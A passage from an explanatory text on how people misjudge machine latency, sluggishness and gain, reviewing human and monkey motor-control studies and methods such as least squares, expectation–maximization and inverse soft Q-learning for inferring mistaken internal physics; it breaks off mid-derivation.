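Gravity hardly changes from place to place, but machines vary widely in how quickly they respond. A loaded van takes longer to pick up speed than a small car, and a robot arm watched over a video link seems to move late. Someone used to one machine may expect the next to respond the same way, just as the students expected the new puck to behave like the old ones.

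A machine can be slow in two ways. With *latency*, it does exactly what the joystick commands, but a fixed time later. A *sluggish* machine starts to respond at once but takes time to gain speed and time to lose it. If $u$ is the joystick position, from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward), the simplest equation for a sluggish machine's speed $v$ is

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = v_{\max}\,u - v,$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the top speed and $\tau$ is the time constant. With the joystick held fully forward, the machine reaches 63% of its top speed after $\tau$ seconds.

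A brief push shows the difference. Suppose the operator pushes the joystick fully forward for one second and then lets go:

| Machine | Speed at release | Speed 1 s after release | Share of the distance still to come at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency of 0.25 s | 100% of top speed | 0% | 25% |
| Time constant of 0.6 s | 81% | 15% | 49% |
| Time constant of 3 s | 28% | 20% | 85% |

If their top speeds are equal, all three machines eventually travel the same distance. The most sluggish one covers most of it after the operator has let go, so an operator who expects it to stop promptly will overshoot. The two kinds of slowness are hard to tell apart in slow, steady manoeuvres. When the commanded speed rises at a constant rate, a machine with a latency of 0.25 s and one with a time constant of 0.25 s both end up 0.25 s behind the command.

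### Steering to a remembered spot

In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people allow for a machine's sluggishness. Fifteen participants sat on a moving platform and used a joystick to steer across a virtual plain. A target appeared on the ground 2.5 to 5.5 m away for one second, and they had to stop where it had been.

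On some trials, the platform stayed still and participants judged their motion by sight, from small triangles on the ground that vanished too quickly to serve as landmarks. On others, they steered in darkness and felt only the platform's movement, mainly through the vestibular organs of the inner ear. On the rest, they could both see and feel their motion. Each participant did about 1,450 trials, with the three conditions mixed at random, and never found out how close they had come to the target.

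The time constant drifted from trial to trial. The joystick mostly controlled speed when the time constant was near 0.6 s, as in ordinary driving, and acceleration when it was near 3 s, as on ice. The researchers adjusted the top speed so that a participant could reach a target at the average distance of 4 m in about 8.5 s whatever the time constant. Their formula gives a top speed of 0.52 m/s for a time constant of 0.6 s and 0.85 m/s for 3 s.

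The quickest way to make the trip is to push fully forward and then fully backward to brake. Because the machine starts and ends at rest, the equation above gives

$$\text{distance} = v_{\max} \times (\text{time forward} - \text{time braking}).$$

For the 4 m trip, braking should last 0.4 s if the time constant is 0.6 s, and 1.9 s if it is 3 s. Participants didn't have to steer this way, but any good strategy involves braking earlier when the machine is more sluggish.

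Participants usually stopped short, covering on average 88% of the target distance when they steered by sight, 85% with both kinds of information and 76% in darkness. To separate this general shortfall from the effect of sluggishness, the researchers calculated a *residual error* for each trial, the distance travelled minus the distance that participant typically travelled for such a target. If people allowed fully for sluggishness, this error would be unrelated to the time constant. The average correlation was 0.36 by sight, 0.37 with both and 0.52 in darkness, which means people tended to go farther when the machine was more sluggish. Errors in direction showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.26.

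Participants braked more when the time constant was larger, but the correlation was 0.62 with vision and only 0.20 in darkness. To estimate where participants would have stopped without adjusting, the researchers took joystick recordings from trials with a moderate time constant and simulated the same movements with other time constants. Participants' actual stopping points in darkness were close to the simulated ones, so they hardly adjusted to the changes without vision.

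### An estimate pulled towards the usual

Stavropoulos and colleagues explain the errors with a Bayesian model of how people estimate the time constant. It works with the logarithm, $\varphi = \log \tau$, which keeps the estimate positive and treats doubling and halving as equally large mistakes. Before moving, the person expects $\varphi$ to be near a prior mean $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$. The motion they sense gives a measurement $m$, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{sensed}}$. Both distributions are normal, so the two combine by the same formula as for the gravity prior. With $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{prior}}/\sigma_{\text{sensed}}$, the estimate is

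$$\hat\varphi = w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}.$$

The researchers set $m$ to the logarithm of the real time constant, which treats the senses as right on average. Undoing the logarithm then gives

$$\hat\tau = \tau^{\,w}\,\tau_0^{\,1-w}, \qquad \tau_0 = e^{\mu}.$$

Suppose the person gives equal weight to the measurement and a prior centred on 1.5 s. They then estimate a true time constant of 3 s as $\sqrt{3 \times 1.5}$ = 2.1 s, and one of 0.6 s as $\sqrt{0.6 \times 1.5}$ = 0.95 s. Their estimates are therefore too low for slow machines and too high for fast ones.

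On the 4 m trip, someone who judges a response time of 3 s to be 2.1 s plans to brake for only 1.4 s. If they follow that plan and then let go, the machine stops at 4.8 m. Someone who judges a response time of 0.6 s to be 0.95 s brakes for too long and stops at 3.75 m. The model therefore predicts both the overshoots with sluggish machines and the undershoots with quick ones.

The researchers fitted $\mu$ and $\lambda$ separately for each participant and condition. They calculated where the participant's joystick movements would have led if the time constant had been $\hat\tau$. They then chose the values of $\mu$ and $\lambda$ that brought these *believed* stopping points as close as possible to where the participant usually stopped for such a target. They reasoned that people stop where they think the target is.

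The average $\lambda$ was 1.02 by sight, 0.80 with both kinds of information and 0.30 in darkness. The formula for $w$ converts these values to weights of about 51%, 39% and 8% on the measurement. With the same 1.5 s prior, a weight of 8% makes a real 3 s seem like 1.6 s and a real 0.6 s seem like 1.4 s, so very different machines seemed almost the same to the participants in darkness.

When the researchers recalculated the residual errors from the believed stopping points, the correlation with the time constant disappeared. On its own, this is weak support for the model, because they had chosen its parameters to make those errors small. But the same procedure didn't remove the correlation for every rival model.

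| Rival model | How it fitted |
|---|---|
| The person updates the prior after every trial | About as well as the fixed prior in all conditions |
| The person assumes one time constant on every trial | About as well in darkness, much worse with vision |
| In darkness, the person reuses the time constant (real or estimated) from the last trial with vision | Predicted a weaker pull towards the average than the data showed |
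| The person estimates nothing and starts braking at a set distance from the target | Predicted a much stronger effect of sluggishness than the data showed |

With vision, the model using a single time constant overcorrected enough to reverse the correlation. For the model to be right, participants would have had to deliberately stop short of where they believed the target was whenever the machine responded slowly.

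The last model in the table is the most important because it has no internal dynamics. It failed, which suggests that participants had some expectation of how the machine would respond. But the researchers tested only a simple version of it. Braking earlier when moving faster also requires no estimate of the time constant, and that strategy would be harder to rule out.

The Bayesian model also simplifies how people sense their own motion. It assumes that they get one measurement of the time constant per trial, and that their believed position then depends only on that estimate and their joystick movements. Real participants could see or feel their speed throughout each trial, so some errors that look like a misjudged time constant may be errors in sensing speed.

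If the model is roughly right, a person in darkness assumes the same wrong time constant for every machine. A person who can see recognises that a machine with a time constant of 3 s is more sluggish than one with 0.6 s, but still misjudges both. To predict that person's behaviour across several machines, an analyst needs to know the prior mean and how much weight the person gives it.

### When people see their results

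Nobody told those participants how they had done, so they had little chance to discover a mistaken belief. In *Internal models in active self-motion estimation*, van Helvert, Selen and colleagues (2025) gave participants feedback after every trial. The participants sat in darkness on a sled that moved sideways. They turned a steering wheel to line themselves up with a remembered target 30 cm away. Each movement took about a second, and a screen then showed where they had stopped and where the target was.

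The experiment varied the *steering gain*, which is how much speed each degree of wheel rotation produces. The gain averaged about 1 cm/s per degree. It stayed constant in some blocks of trials, while in others it drifted, so each trial's gain was close to the previous one's. In a third kind of block, the researchers shuffled the drifting values so that one trial's gain did not predict the next. If people steer only by the motion they feel, they should behave the same way in all three kinds of block, but if they have learned the gain, they should carry it over from one trial to the next when it drifts.

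The 24 participants in the analysis did both. In the shuffled blocks, they turned the wheel in much the same way at every gain for the first 0.3 s, then corrected. In the drifting blocks, they turned it farther on low-gain trials from the start. The difference between the two kinds of block was significant by 0.14 s into the movement, before felt motion had visibly affected how they turned the wheel in the shuffled blocks.

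Felt motion still mattered when the gain jumped without warning from 1.0 to 1.4 cm/s per degree. Someone who turned the wheel as before would have travelled 42 cm, overshooting by 12 cm. On the first trial after the jump, participants overshot by less than 12 cm in every kind of block, so they must have corrected along the way.

The average error was 0.3 cm or less in each condition, so these participants had no lasting misjudgement of the gain. In a similar task, Stavropoulos and colleagues found a clear bias and no sign that people used the drift. Van Helvert and colleagues suggest that the results differed because their own participants got feedback and because the earlier platform often moved at nearly constant speed. The inner ear responds mainly to acceleration, so it detects such motion poorly. The drift was also easier to exploit on the sled, where the correlation between one trial's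 gain and the next was above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the logarithm of the time constant in the earlier experiment.

The experiment by Van Helvert and colleagues shows that people learn a machine's gain, which is how strongly it responds, but it doesn't establish how they learn it. The researchers conclude that people learn it mainly from felt motion, because the feedback on the screen came too late to help with corrections during a trial. But people could make those corrections without having learned the gain. The evidence for learning is the carry-over between trials, which the feedback on the screen could have produced.

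### A delay that people treat as distance

It is less clear that people have a belief about latency itself. In *State-Based Delay Representation and Its Transfer from a Game of Pong* (Avraham, Leib and colleagues, 2017), people played a version of the video game Pong, moving a paddle with a hand they couldn't see. After some normal play, the paddle began to follow the hand 0.1 s late.

If the hand moves at 20 cm/s, a paddle with this delay trails it by 2 cm. The player could interpret the gap in several ways:

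- as a time lag, so that the hand is now where the paddle will be in 0.1 s;
- as a fixed offset, with the paddle always 2 cm behind;
- as a change in gain, so that the hand has to move 12 cm to move the paddle 10 cm;
- as a mechanical link, as though a spring and a damper dragged a heavy paddle along.

To test whether players had learned the time lag, the researchers had them reach for targets without seeing their hand or the paddle. A player who has learned the lag should reach accurately, because a delayed paddle catches up once the hand stops. But after 30 minutes of delayed Pong, nine players reached an average of 1.7 cm farther than before, for targets 10 cm away. Eight others who played without the delay did not. In a second experiment with 20 players, the increase was 1.6 cm for targets 12 cm away, and whether the delay had appeared suddenly or grown gradually made no significant difference.

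Two more experiments, with 20 people each, separated the remaining explanations. After delayed Pong, players made larger movements when they followed a moving target with an unseen hand. Their movements weren't significantly earlier, as a learned time lag would make them, or consistently shifted to one side, as a fixed offset would make them. The movements also grew by a similar proportion whether the target moved slowly or fast. A mechanical link would enlarge fast movements more than slow ones, and one that imitated a 0.1 s delay would enlarge even the fastest motion in this experiment by less than 0.5%. Avraham and colleagues concluded that the players had treated the delay as a change in gain.

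Leib, Karniel and Mussa-Ivaldi (2017), in *The Mechanical Representation of Temporal Delays*, reached a different conclusion with a longer delay of 0.25 s. Their argument starts from an approximation. If $x(t)$ is the position of a cursor that follows the hand with delay $L$, the hand is now at $x(t+L)$, and for short delays

$$x(t+L) \approx x(t) + L\,\dot{x}(t) + \frac{L^2}{2}\,\ddot{x}(t).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the equation for a mass that the hand pulls through a spring, with a damper resisting the mass's motion. Damping divided by spring stiffness corresponds to $L$, and mass divided by stiffness corresponds to $L^2/2$. A person could therefore cope fairly well with a short delay by believing that the cursor is heavy and hard to move.

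Fifty people tracked a target that swung back and forth, using either a delayed cursor or one that followed the mechanical equation. Those who practised with the delay did no worse when the mechanical cursor appeared unexpectedly, but those who practised with the mechanical cursor did significantly worse when the delay appeared. The researchers take this as evidence that both groups had learned a mechanical relationship.

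The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. A mass on a spring smooths out small jerks of the hand, while a delayed cursor reproduces all of them, so the mechanical cursor may just have been easier to keep on target. The timing of participants' grip is better evidence for the mechanical account. With both altered cursors, they changed that timing as though they were also pulling against a spring, even though the handle was no harder to move.

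The two experiments don't settle whether people treat a delay as a gain or as a mechanical load. They used different delays and tasks, and Leib and colleagues didn't test the gain explanation. *Neglect-Like Effects on Drawing Symmetry Induced by Adaptation* notes that either account can explain why people's movements become too long, and uses gain in its model because it is simpler. People may also sometimes learn the time lag itself. Leib and colleagues cite a study of newly learned finger movements that found evidence of this, and they expect their own account to fail for long delays.

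After people played Pong with a delay, their hands came to rest too far away. A wrong belief about the length of the delay cannot explain this error, because a delay of any length makes no difference to where a stationary hand should be. An analyst who models an operator's mistake as a single wrong constant, the latency, therefore cannot describe the error without adding a gain to the equations.

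### What latency costs

Latency measurably slows people who control robots remotely. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) had operators move a simulated robot hand to random positions and orientations as quickly as possible, with 10 trials per condition. The system had a baseline delay of about 33 ms. For a target 2 cm across, adding 200 ms raised the average completion time from about 13 s to 26 s, and adding 800 ms raised it to about 62 s. Reducing the delay below about 100 ms brought little further benefit. The team reports that operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then reversed.

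Some of this waiting is good strategy. An operator can avoid reacting to an out-of-date picture by making a small move, stopping until its effect appears, and then moving again. Engineers have known about this move-and-wait strategy since Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell's work on remote manipulation in the early 1960s. Each stop adds at least one delay. At 200 ms a stop, an extra 13 s would take 65 stops, which is a lot for a task that originally took 13 s, so the operators probably needed more corrections as well as more waiting.

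Even the extra corrections don't show that operators misjudged the latency. Someone who knows the exact delay still sees every slip of the hand late, so the slip has longer to grow before they can respond. Delay also adds some time to a task however well the operator judges it. The Maniformer team found that each additional 100 ms of delay in the robot's gripper added about 200 ms to picking up and placing an object, because the gripper has to close once and open once.

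Operators also don't always know what kind of delay they are dealing with. The team found that some smoothing filters took less than 0.01 ms to compute but made the robot lag by more than 200 ms at certain speeds of movement. An engineer who timed only the computation would miss this lag, and an operator could easily mistake it for a slow video link.

Removing the delay without warning reveals more about what people expect than timing them does. Leib and colleagues did this at the end of each trial by gradually bringing the cursor back into line with the hand. During the last five seconds, with no delay left, the cursor ran ahead of the target because participants were still moving their hands early to compensate for the delay.

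## How are the mistaken constants computed from a person's actions?

Experiments with falling balls and machines that respond slowly show that people often act on the wrong value of a constant. To predict what a particular person will do next, an analyst needs to know the value that person is using. It is easiest to compute when the person's goal is known and the constant is the only unknown.

Suppose someone slides pucks at targets 1, 2 and 3 m away, on a surface with a real friction coefficient of 0.2, and the pucks stop at 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 m. A person who believes that the coefficient is $\mu_b$ launches each puck so that it travels $\mu_b/0.2$ times the target distance. The analyst therefore needs the ratio $r$ that best relates the stopping points $x_i$ to the targets $d_i$. Least squares picks the $r$ that minimises the sum of the squared differences $(x_i - r d_i)^2$, which gives

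$$r = \frac{\sum d_i x_i}{\sum d_i^2} = \frac{1(1.6) + 2(2.9) + 3(4.5)}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{20.9}{14} = 1.49.$$

The believed friction is 0.2 × 1.49, or 0.30. Three slides are enough here because they agree closely, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.32. That interval assumes the same scatter at every distance. If the scatter grows in proportion to distance, the analyst should instead average the three separate ratios (1.60, 1.45 and 1.50), which again gives 0.30.

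### The outcome that never happened

Engineers normally estimate a system's dynamics from records of its state, the action someone took and the state that followed. For the pucks, this method gives the wrong answer. The pucks left the person's hand at 2.51, 3.37 and 4.20 m/s, and an engineer who fits a friction coefficient to those speeds and the stopping distances gets 0.2, the friction that stopped the pucks. To get 0.3, the coefficient the person assumed, the engineer has to replace each stopping distance with the distance the person *expected*.

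In the puck task, the expected distance is the target distance, since the person expects a single launch to reach the target. Someone steering a cursor makes dozens of small movements and doesn't expect any one of them to reach the target. The recorded data include where each movement led but not where the person expected it to lead. Reddy and colleagues say this is why standard methods for learning dynamics don't work on false beliefs.

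The analyst can instead start from candidate beliefs. For each one, the analyst calculates how a person who held it would act, then how probable the recorded actions would be under that belief. In the earlier example, the person has four launch speeds to choose from and the target is 2 m away. Suppose that in ten attempts they choose 2.80 m/s once, 3.43 m/s eight times and 3.96 m/s once.

| Believed friction | Chance of 2.80 m/s | Chance of 3.43 m/s | Chance of 3.96 m/s | Log-likelihood of the ten choices |
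|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98.7% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | −60.1 |
| 0.25 | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.08% | −13.3 |
| 0.30 | 8.9% | 82.2% | 8.9% | −6.4 |
| 0.35 | 1.9% | 49.1% | 49.1% | −10.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.5% | 22.2% | 77.3% | −17.6 |

The choices are most probable at 0.30, about 50 times as probable as at 0.35 and 1,000 times as probable as at 0.25. Reddy and colleagues mention that Rafferty and others had applied this kind of search to educational games, choosing the student's misconception from a fixed list.

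A fixed list of candidate values works for one constant but becomes impractical for several. Ten values for each of eight constants make 100 million combinations, and the analyst must find the best plan for each. Random sampling reduces the work but leaves large gaps. For Lunar Lander's seven physics settings, Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations and fitted a probability to each. An even grid of 100 combinations would have fewer than two values per setting.

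### Linear systems with quadratic costs

The best plan is much easier to find if the dynamics are linear and the cost depends on squared quantities. Suppose a driver is $x$ metres from the centre of a lane, and a steering input $u$ changes the offset to $x + bu$ one step later. The driver wants to keep the total of $x^2 + u^2$ over all future steps as low as possible. The best rule is $u = -Kx$, where

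$$K = \frac{bP}{1 + b^2P}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{4}{b^2}}\right).$$

Here $P x^2$ is the total future cost of starting at offset $x$. If $b$ is really 1, the driver should use $K = 0.62$. A driver who believes $b$ is only 0.5 uses $K = 0.78$. From an offset of 1 m, this driver expects to be 0.61 m from the centre after one step but ends up at 0.22 m.

An analyst can recover the person's belief about $b$ in two steps. A regression of steering inputs on offsets gives $K = 0.78$, and the formula then gives the $b$ for which this $K$ would be best. Only one $b$ fits, because $K$ falls steadily as $b$ rises.

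Engineers who modelled pilots as optimal controllers in the 1970s usually assumed that the pilot knew how the aircraft responded. Baron and Berliner extended this kind of model to operators whose internal model differs from the real system. They asked how a given false belief changes behaviour. Estimating the belief is the reverse problem, in which the behaviour is known and the belief must be inferred from it.

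More recent work deals with an observer who knows much less. Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, consider an observer who sees only noisy measurements of the state and has to infer both the dynamics and the costs. For a matrix version of the driver's problem, the state changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = (A - BK)x_t + \text{noise},$$

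where $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself and $B$ how inputs change it. When the task has no fixed end, the measurements determine only the combined matrix $A - BK$. Many different combinations of dynamics and costs produce the same matrix.

Recording some of the control inputs helps because they give information about $K$ itself. A known deadline also helps because the best $K$ changes as the deadline approaches, and each change gives the observer another equation. If the observer already knows $B$ and the costs, Geadah and colleagues' method can calculate $A$ from the combined matrix by repeated approximation.

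This method can't estimate false beliefs because it assumes that the controller knows the real $A$ and $B$. An analyst who assumed this about the driver would have to explain $K = 0.78$ some other way, for instance by concluding that the driver minds steering effort only 0.36 times as much as they really do. To allow for a false belief, the analyst would need one $A$ and $B$ for the world and another for the driver, which adds unknowns to a problem that already has too many. It therefore helps to record what the person does with the controls as well as where the machine goes.

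### A monkey's beliefs about a cursor

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, estimated false beliefs from the behaviour of two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys moved a cursor through a brain–machine interface, which converts activity in the brain's motor cortex into movement on a screen. The experimenters choose the real dynamics of such an interface and so know them exactly, which removes a major difficulty.

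The electrodes picked up an average of 26 neural signals per session in one monkey and 39 in the other, each from a single neuron or a small cluster. If $u_t$ is the list of recent spike counts, the cursor's velocity was

$$v_t = B u_t + b,$$

where each column of $B$ is the push that one signal gives the cursor. The researchers set these pushes in about 40 calibration trials, so that the cursor went roughly where the monkey seemed to intend. The monkeys then hit nearly 100% of their targets, usually in less than a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

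The researchers suspected that the monkeys had a slightly different velocity equation in mind:

$$\tilde v_t = \tilde A\,\tilde v_{t-1} + \tilde B u_t + \tilde b.$$

The tildes mark the monkey's version. $\tilde A$ is how much velocity the monkey expects to carry over from one 33 ms step to the next, and $\tilde B$ contains the pushes it expects from its neural activity. For the monkey with 26 signals, these terms contain 58 unknown numbers.

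The monkeys also saw the cursor late. New targets took 100 ms to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 ms in the other. The monkeys' commands still pointed most accurately at the target when the researchers drew them from the cursor's current position, not the outdated position the monkeys could see. The monkeys therefore seem to have predicted where the cursor was.

To estimate the unknown numbers, the researchers assumed that the monkey aims straight at the target from this predicted position, with some random error. They used a standard statistical procedure called *expectation–maximization*, or EM:

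1. Start with a guess at $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde b$.
2. At each moment, take the last cursor state the monkey could have seen, and use the guess and the neural activity since then to predict a short path up to the present. Adjust the path as a compromise between the guess and the assumption that the monkey is aiming at the target.
3. Find the values of $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde b$ that best fit the adjusted paths.
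4. Repeat from step 2 with the new values, up to 5,000 times.

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013) used EM to estimate the sensory delay as well in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, an earlier study of one monkey. In the later study, they fixed the delay at its measured value. Neither the later procedure nor its results depend on a detailed reward, but the fit does penalise squared deviations from the target because the random error in aiming follows a bell curve.

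Fitting a model on the assumption that the monkey aims straight at the target could make any monkey look accurate, so the researchers tested each model on trials they had left out of the fit, and they didn't use the target to calculate the monkey's predictions for those trials. They measured the angle by which the cursor would miss the target if it kept going, then the same angle for the position and velocity the monkey supposedly expected. The mismatch between the monkey's model and the real one explained about 65% of the error, 70% in one monkey and 59% in the other. On many trials where the cursor took a roundabout path, the path the monkey supposedly expected pointed straight at the target throughout.

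### Errors that look like noise

Most of the mismatch was in $\tilde B$, the pushes that the monkey expected from its neurons. When the researchers removed $\tilde A$ and compared velocities without smoothing, the fitted models still explained 54% and 46% of the errors. So these monkeys were more like the simulated grid users who were wrong about what their buttons did than like someone with a wrong friction coefficient.

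The errors also had no consistent direction, unlike the puck misses. In a simplified example, a monkey expects each of three neurons to push the cursor up, but only one does, while another pushes it right and the third pushes it left. When the target is straight above, the cursor goes up, right or left, depending on which neuron is most active. The misses average out to zero and look random from the cursor's movements alone, but an observer who also records the neurons can predict every one.

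Golub and colleagues confirmed that the model needed the neural recordings, because it no longer explained the errors when they fitted it to cursor velocities instead. This limits what the result implies for a person with a joystick, who gives the analyst only two numbers at a time. The person's false beliefs can be recovered only if they distort those two numbers in a consistent way, as a wrong friction coefficient does.

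The monkeys might also have known the real mapping and failed to act on it. In a comment published with *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, a reviewer asked whether some patterns of neural activity are harder to produce than others. The researchers found that the monkeys could move the cursor in every direction, with gaps between directions typically smaller than a quarter of a degree, but some directions could still have been harder to produce than others.

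Better evidence against neural noise as the cause of the mismatch comes from a simulation of monkeys with correct beliefs and realistic noise. The fitted models made the simulated monkeys' errors larger but made the real monkeys' errors much smaller.

Cursor speed provided a separate check, because the fit assumed nothing about how fast the monkeys wanted to move the cursor. The fitted models implied that the monkeys meant to hold the cursor stiller before each movement and move it faster during it than they actually did. Both intentions make sense for the task.

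The researchers also changed the real mapping partway through the experiments with one monkey. They refitted the monkey's beliefs on a moving window of 48 trials and saw them drift towards the new mapping, then back after the original mapping returned. The method works even when a belief changes, as long as it changes slowly compared with the window.

The evidence about how the monkeys kept track of the cursor is weaker. Models with different tracking rules, including one with no prediction, explained similar amounts of error on the left-out trials. The researchers rejected the model without prediction because it requires commands to point most accurately from the delayed position, and its commands did not.

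### Inverse soft Q-learning

It is reasonable to assume that a person aims a cursor straight at its target when nothing is in the way, but a person landing a spacecraft must also slow down and stay upright. Reddy and colleagues developed *inverse soft Q-learning* for such tasks. It assumes that the person follows the soft-optimal policy under their internal dynamics $T_\phi$, and it requires a known reward for each task.

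The difficulty is that $\phi$ affects the person's actions only through the action values $Q$, which normally take a lot of planning to compute. The researchers avoid solving the planning problem afresh for each candidate $\phi$ by fitting the action values and the physics together. Each task $i$ gets its own function $Q_{\theta_i}$, with adjustable numbers $\theta_i$, because a different target makes different actions attractive. All the tasks share the same $\phi$. The fit solves

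$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} -\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_{\theta_i,\phi}(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ for all } i, s, a.$$

$D_i$ is the set of recorded states and actions for task $i$, and $\pi_{\theta_i}$ is the soft-optimal policy that $Q_{\theta_i}$ implies. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the person's recorded actions, so reducing it makes those actions more probable under the policy.

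The physics parameters don't appear in that sum at all. Without the constraint, the fit would find action values that match the person's choices and learn nothing about $\phi$. The constraint involves the *soft Bellman error*,

$$\delta_{\theta_i,\phi}(s,a) = Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_\phi(\cdot|s,a)}\left[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\theta_i}(s')\right],$$

which is the gap between how good an action seems to the person, judging by their choices, and how good it would be if the physics were $\phi$.

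In the ten puck launches, for example, the person chose 3.43 m/s eight times as often as 2.80 m/s, so under the soft-optimal rule the faster launch must have seemed better by log 8, or about 2.1 units of reward. If the person believed friction was 0.3, the faster launch would seem better by 2.2 units, which is close. If they believed it was 0.2, the faster launch would seem worse by 5 units, so no set of action values can both satisfy the constraint at 0.2 and match the choices.

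An exact constraint at every state and action is hard to impose, so the researchers replace it with a penalty and minimise

$$c(\theta,\phi) = \sum_i \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} -\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a|s) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \int \sum_a \delta_{\theta_i,\phi}(s,a)^2\, ds.$$

The number $\rho$ sets the penalty for violating the Bellman equation. If it is too small, the action values can match the person's choices without reflecting the physics. If it is very large, the fit may satisfy the equation but explain the choices poorly. $\rho$ has no natural value, and the researchers used 0.002 in their grid task and 2 in a task with continuous motion.

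Because motion is continuous, the integral covers infinitely many states. The researchers therefore check the Bellman error only at a sample of states, which they collect by letting a random policy act in the real environment. This is practical, but random actions may rarely reach the states that matter most to a skilled person, and the constraint is not enforced in regions the sample misses.

The other problem is the average over next states inside $\delta$, which the researchers avoid by assuming that the person expects exactly one next state for each action. A person who thinks the friction is 0.3 fits this assumption, but a person who thinks it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't. The researchers point out that an analyst could average over a sample of possible next states instead.

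### Recovering a belief about inertia

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on the simulated arrow-key user who ignores inertia. The user moves a point around a square with sides of length 1 and has up to 200 steps to get within 0.02 of a target. The state consists of the point's position and velocity in each direction. For horizontal motion, the dynamics are

$$x' = x + a_{13}v + b_{11}u, \qquad v' = a_{33}v + b_{31}u,$$

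where $u$ is 0.01 for a press of the right key and −0.01 for the left. Vertical motion has four matching coefficients, which makes eight in all.

| Coefficients | What they describe | Real value | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_{13}$, $a_{24}$ | How far the current velocity carries the point in one step | 1 | 1 |
| $a_{33}$, $a_{44}$ | How much velocity is left after one step | 1 | 0 |
| $b_{11}$, $b_{22}$ | How far a key press shifts the point directly | 0 | 1 |
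| $b_{31}$, $b_{42}$ | How much a key press changes the velocity | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the point is at 0.50 and moving right by 0.03 per step when the user presses left. The user expects it to move to 0.52 and stop. Instead, it moves to 0.53 and is still moving right by 0.02 per step.

The researchers gave the algorithm 1,000 attempts at each of 49 targets, and it recovered all eight of the user's values, so the penalty and the sampled states didn't stop it from finding the right answer. But several conditions made the test easier. The user chose actions by exactly the rule the algorithm assumes, and the true beliefs belonged to the family of equations that the researchers fitted. Each coefficient could range only from 0 to 1, and every correct value was at one end of that range, so estimates could be wrong in only one direction, which made these values easier to recover than a belief such as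 0.7.

The amount of data was also far beyond what a person could provide. At ten seconds per attempt, 49,000 attempts would take 136 hours. In the Lunar Lander study, the researchers collected only 45 unassisted attempts from each participant.

### What each method requires

| | Least squares for the puck | Golub and colleagues | Inverse soft Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Targets and stopping points | Neural activity, cursor motion and targets | States, actions and rewards |
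| Unknown numbers in the internal dynamics | 1 | 58 with 26 neural signals, 84 with 39 | 8 in the inertia test |
| Amount of data | 3 slides | On average, 169 successful trials per session for one monkey and 277 trials per block for the other | 49,000 simulated attempts |
| Main computation | One division | Up to 5,000 rounds of EM | Gradient descent on 49 small neural networks and the 8 coefficients |

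We can't rank the methods by efficiency from these amounts because the tasks differ so much. A neural recording gives dozens of numbers every 33 ms, while a key press gives one choice out of four. Inverse soft Q-learning also has to estimate far more than the physics. To find eight numbers, the inertia test used 49 networks with about 14,300 adjustable numbers in total, if each network took the four state values as input and gave one output per key.

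The linear methods are fast because they restrict what the person can believe. With this restriction, each round of EM has an exact solution, and the fit never gets worse from one round to the next. Geadah and colleagues warn that EM can still settle on a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess, so an analyst should run it from several starting points.

Inverse soft Q-learning allows almost any dynamics, but the analyst has to specify the full reward. For the puck, the analyst has to state how much worse a 1 m miss is than a 0.5 m miss, and how large both penalties are, because the size of the rewards determines how random the person's choices should be. Golub and colleagues' method requires only the target's position and the assumption that the person aims straight at it.

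Another difference is that Golub and colleagues include sensory delay in their model, while Reddy and colleagues leave it out. Ignoring the delay can change the estimated physics. Suppose the arrow-key user held the same beliefs but saw everything one step late. They would predict the next position by adding the old velocity and the key press to the old position. Since the old position plus the old velocity equals the current position, their prediction would be the current position plus the key press, with nothing added for the current velocity. An analyst who assumed the user saw the point without delay would conclude that the user believed $a_{13}$ was 0, when they actually believed it was 1.

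## Can mistaken physics be told apart from what a person wants?

An analyst who knows either what a person is trying to do or what they believe can work out the other, but often the analyst knows neither.

Suppose someone launches a puck across a level table at 3.43 m/s, and nobody has marked a target. If the person believes that the friction coefficient is $\mu_b$ and wants the puck to travel a distance $d$, the launch formula gives

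$$\mu_b\, d = \frac{v^2}{2g} = 0.60 \text{ m}.$$

The launch determines only the product of the person's believed friction and intended distance. A believed friction of 0.3 and an intended distance of 2 m give the same product as 0.2 and 3 m, or 0.15 and 4 m. Repeating the launch measures the product more precisely but doesn't separate the two factors. Asking the person to aim somewhere else doesn't help either, because each new launch adds one equation and one new unknown distance.

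### Adding a slope

To separate the two, the analyst needs a situation in which friction and distance enter the formula differently. A slope is one such situation. (The calculation here is original, not a published result.)

Suppose the person now slides the puck up a slope at angle $\alpha$ and wants it to go the same unknown distance. The slope rises 10 cm for every metre along it, so $\sin\alpha = 0.1$. Gravity now slows the puck as well as friction, and the launch speed satisfies

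$$v^2 = 2gd\,(\mu_b\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha).$$

Someone who believes that friction is 0.30 and wants the puck to travel 2 m launches it at 3.95 m/s. If $v_1$ is the speed on the level and $v_2$ the speed on the slope, the two equations together give

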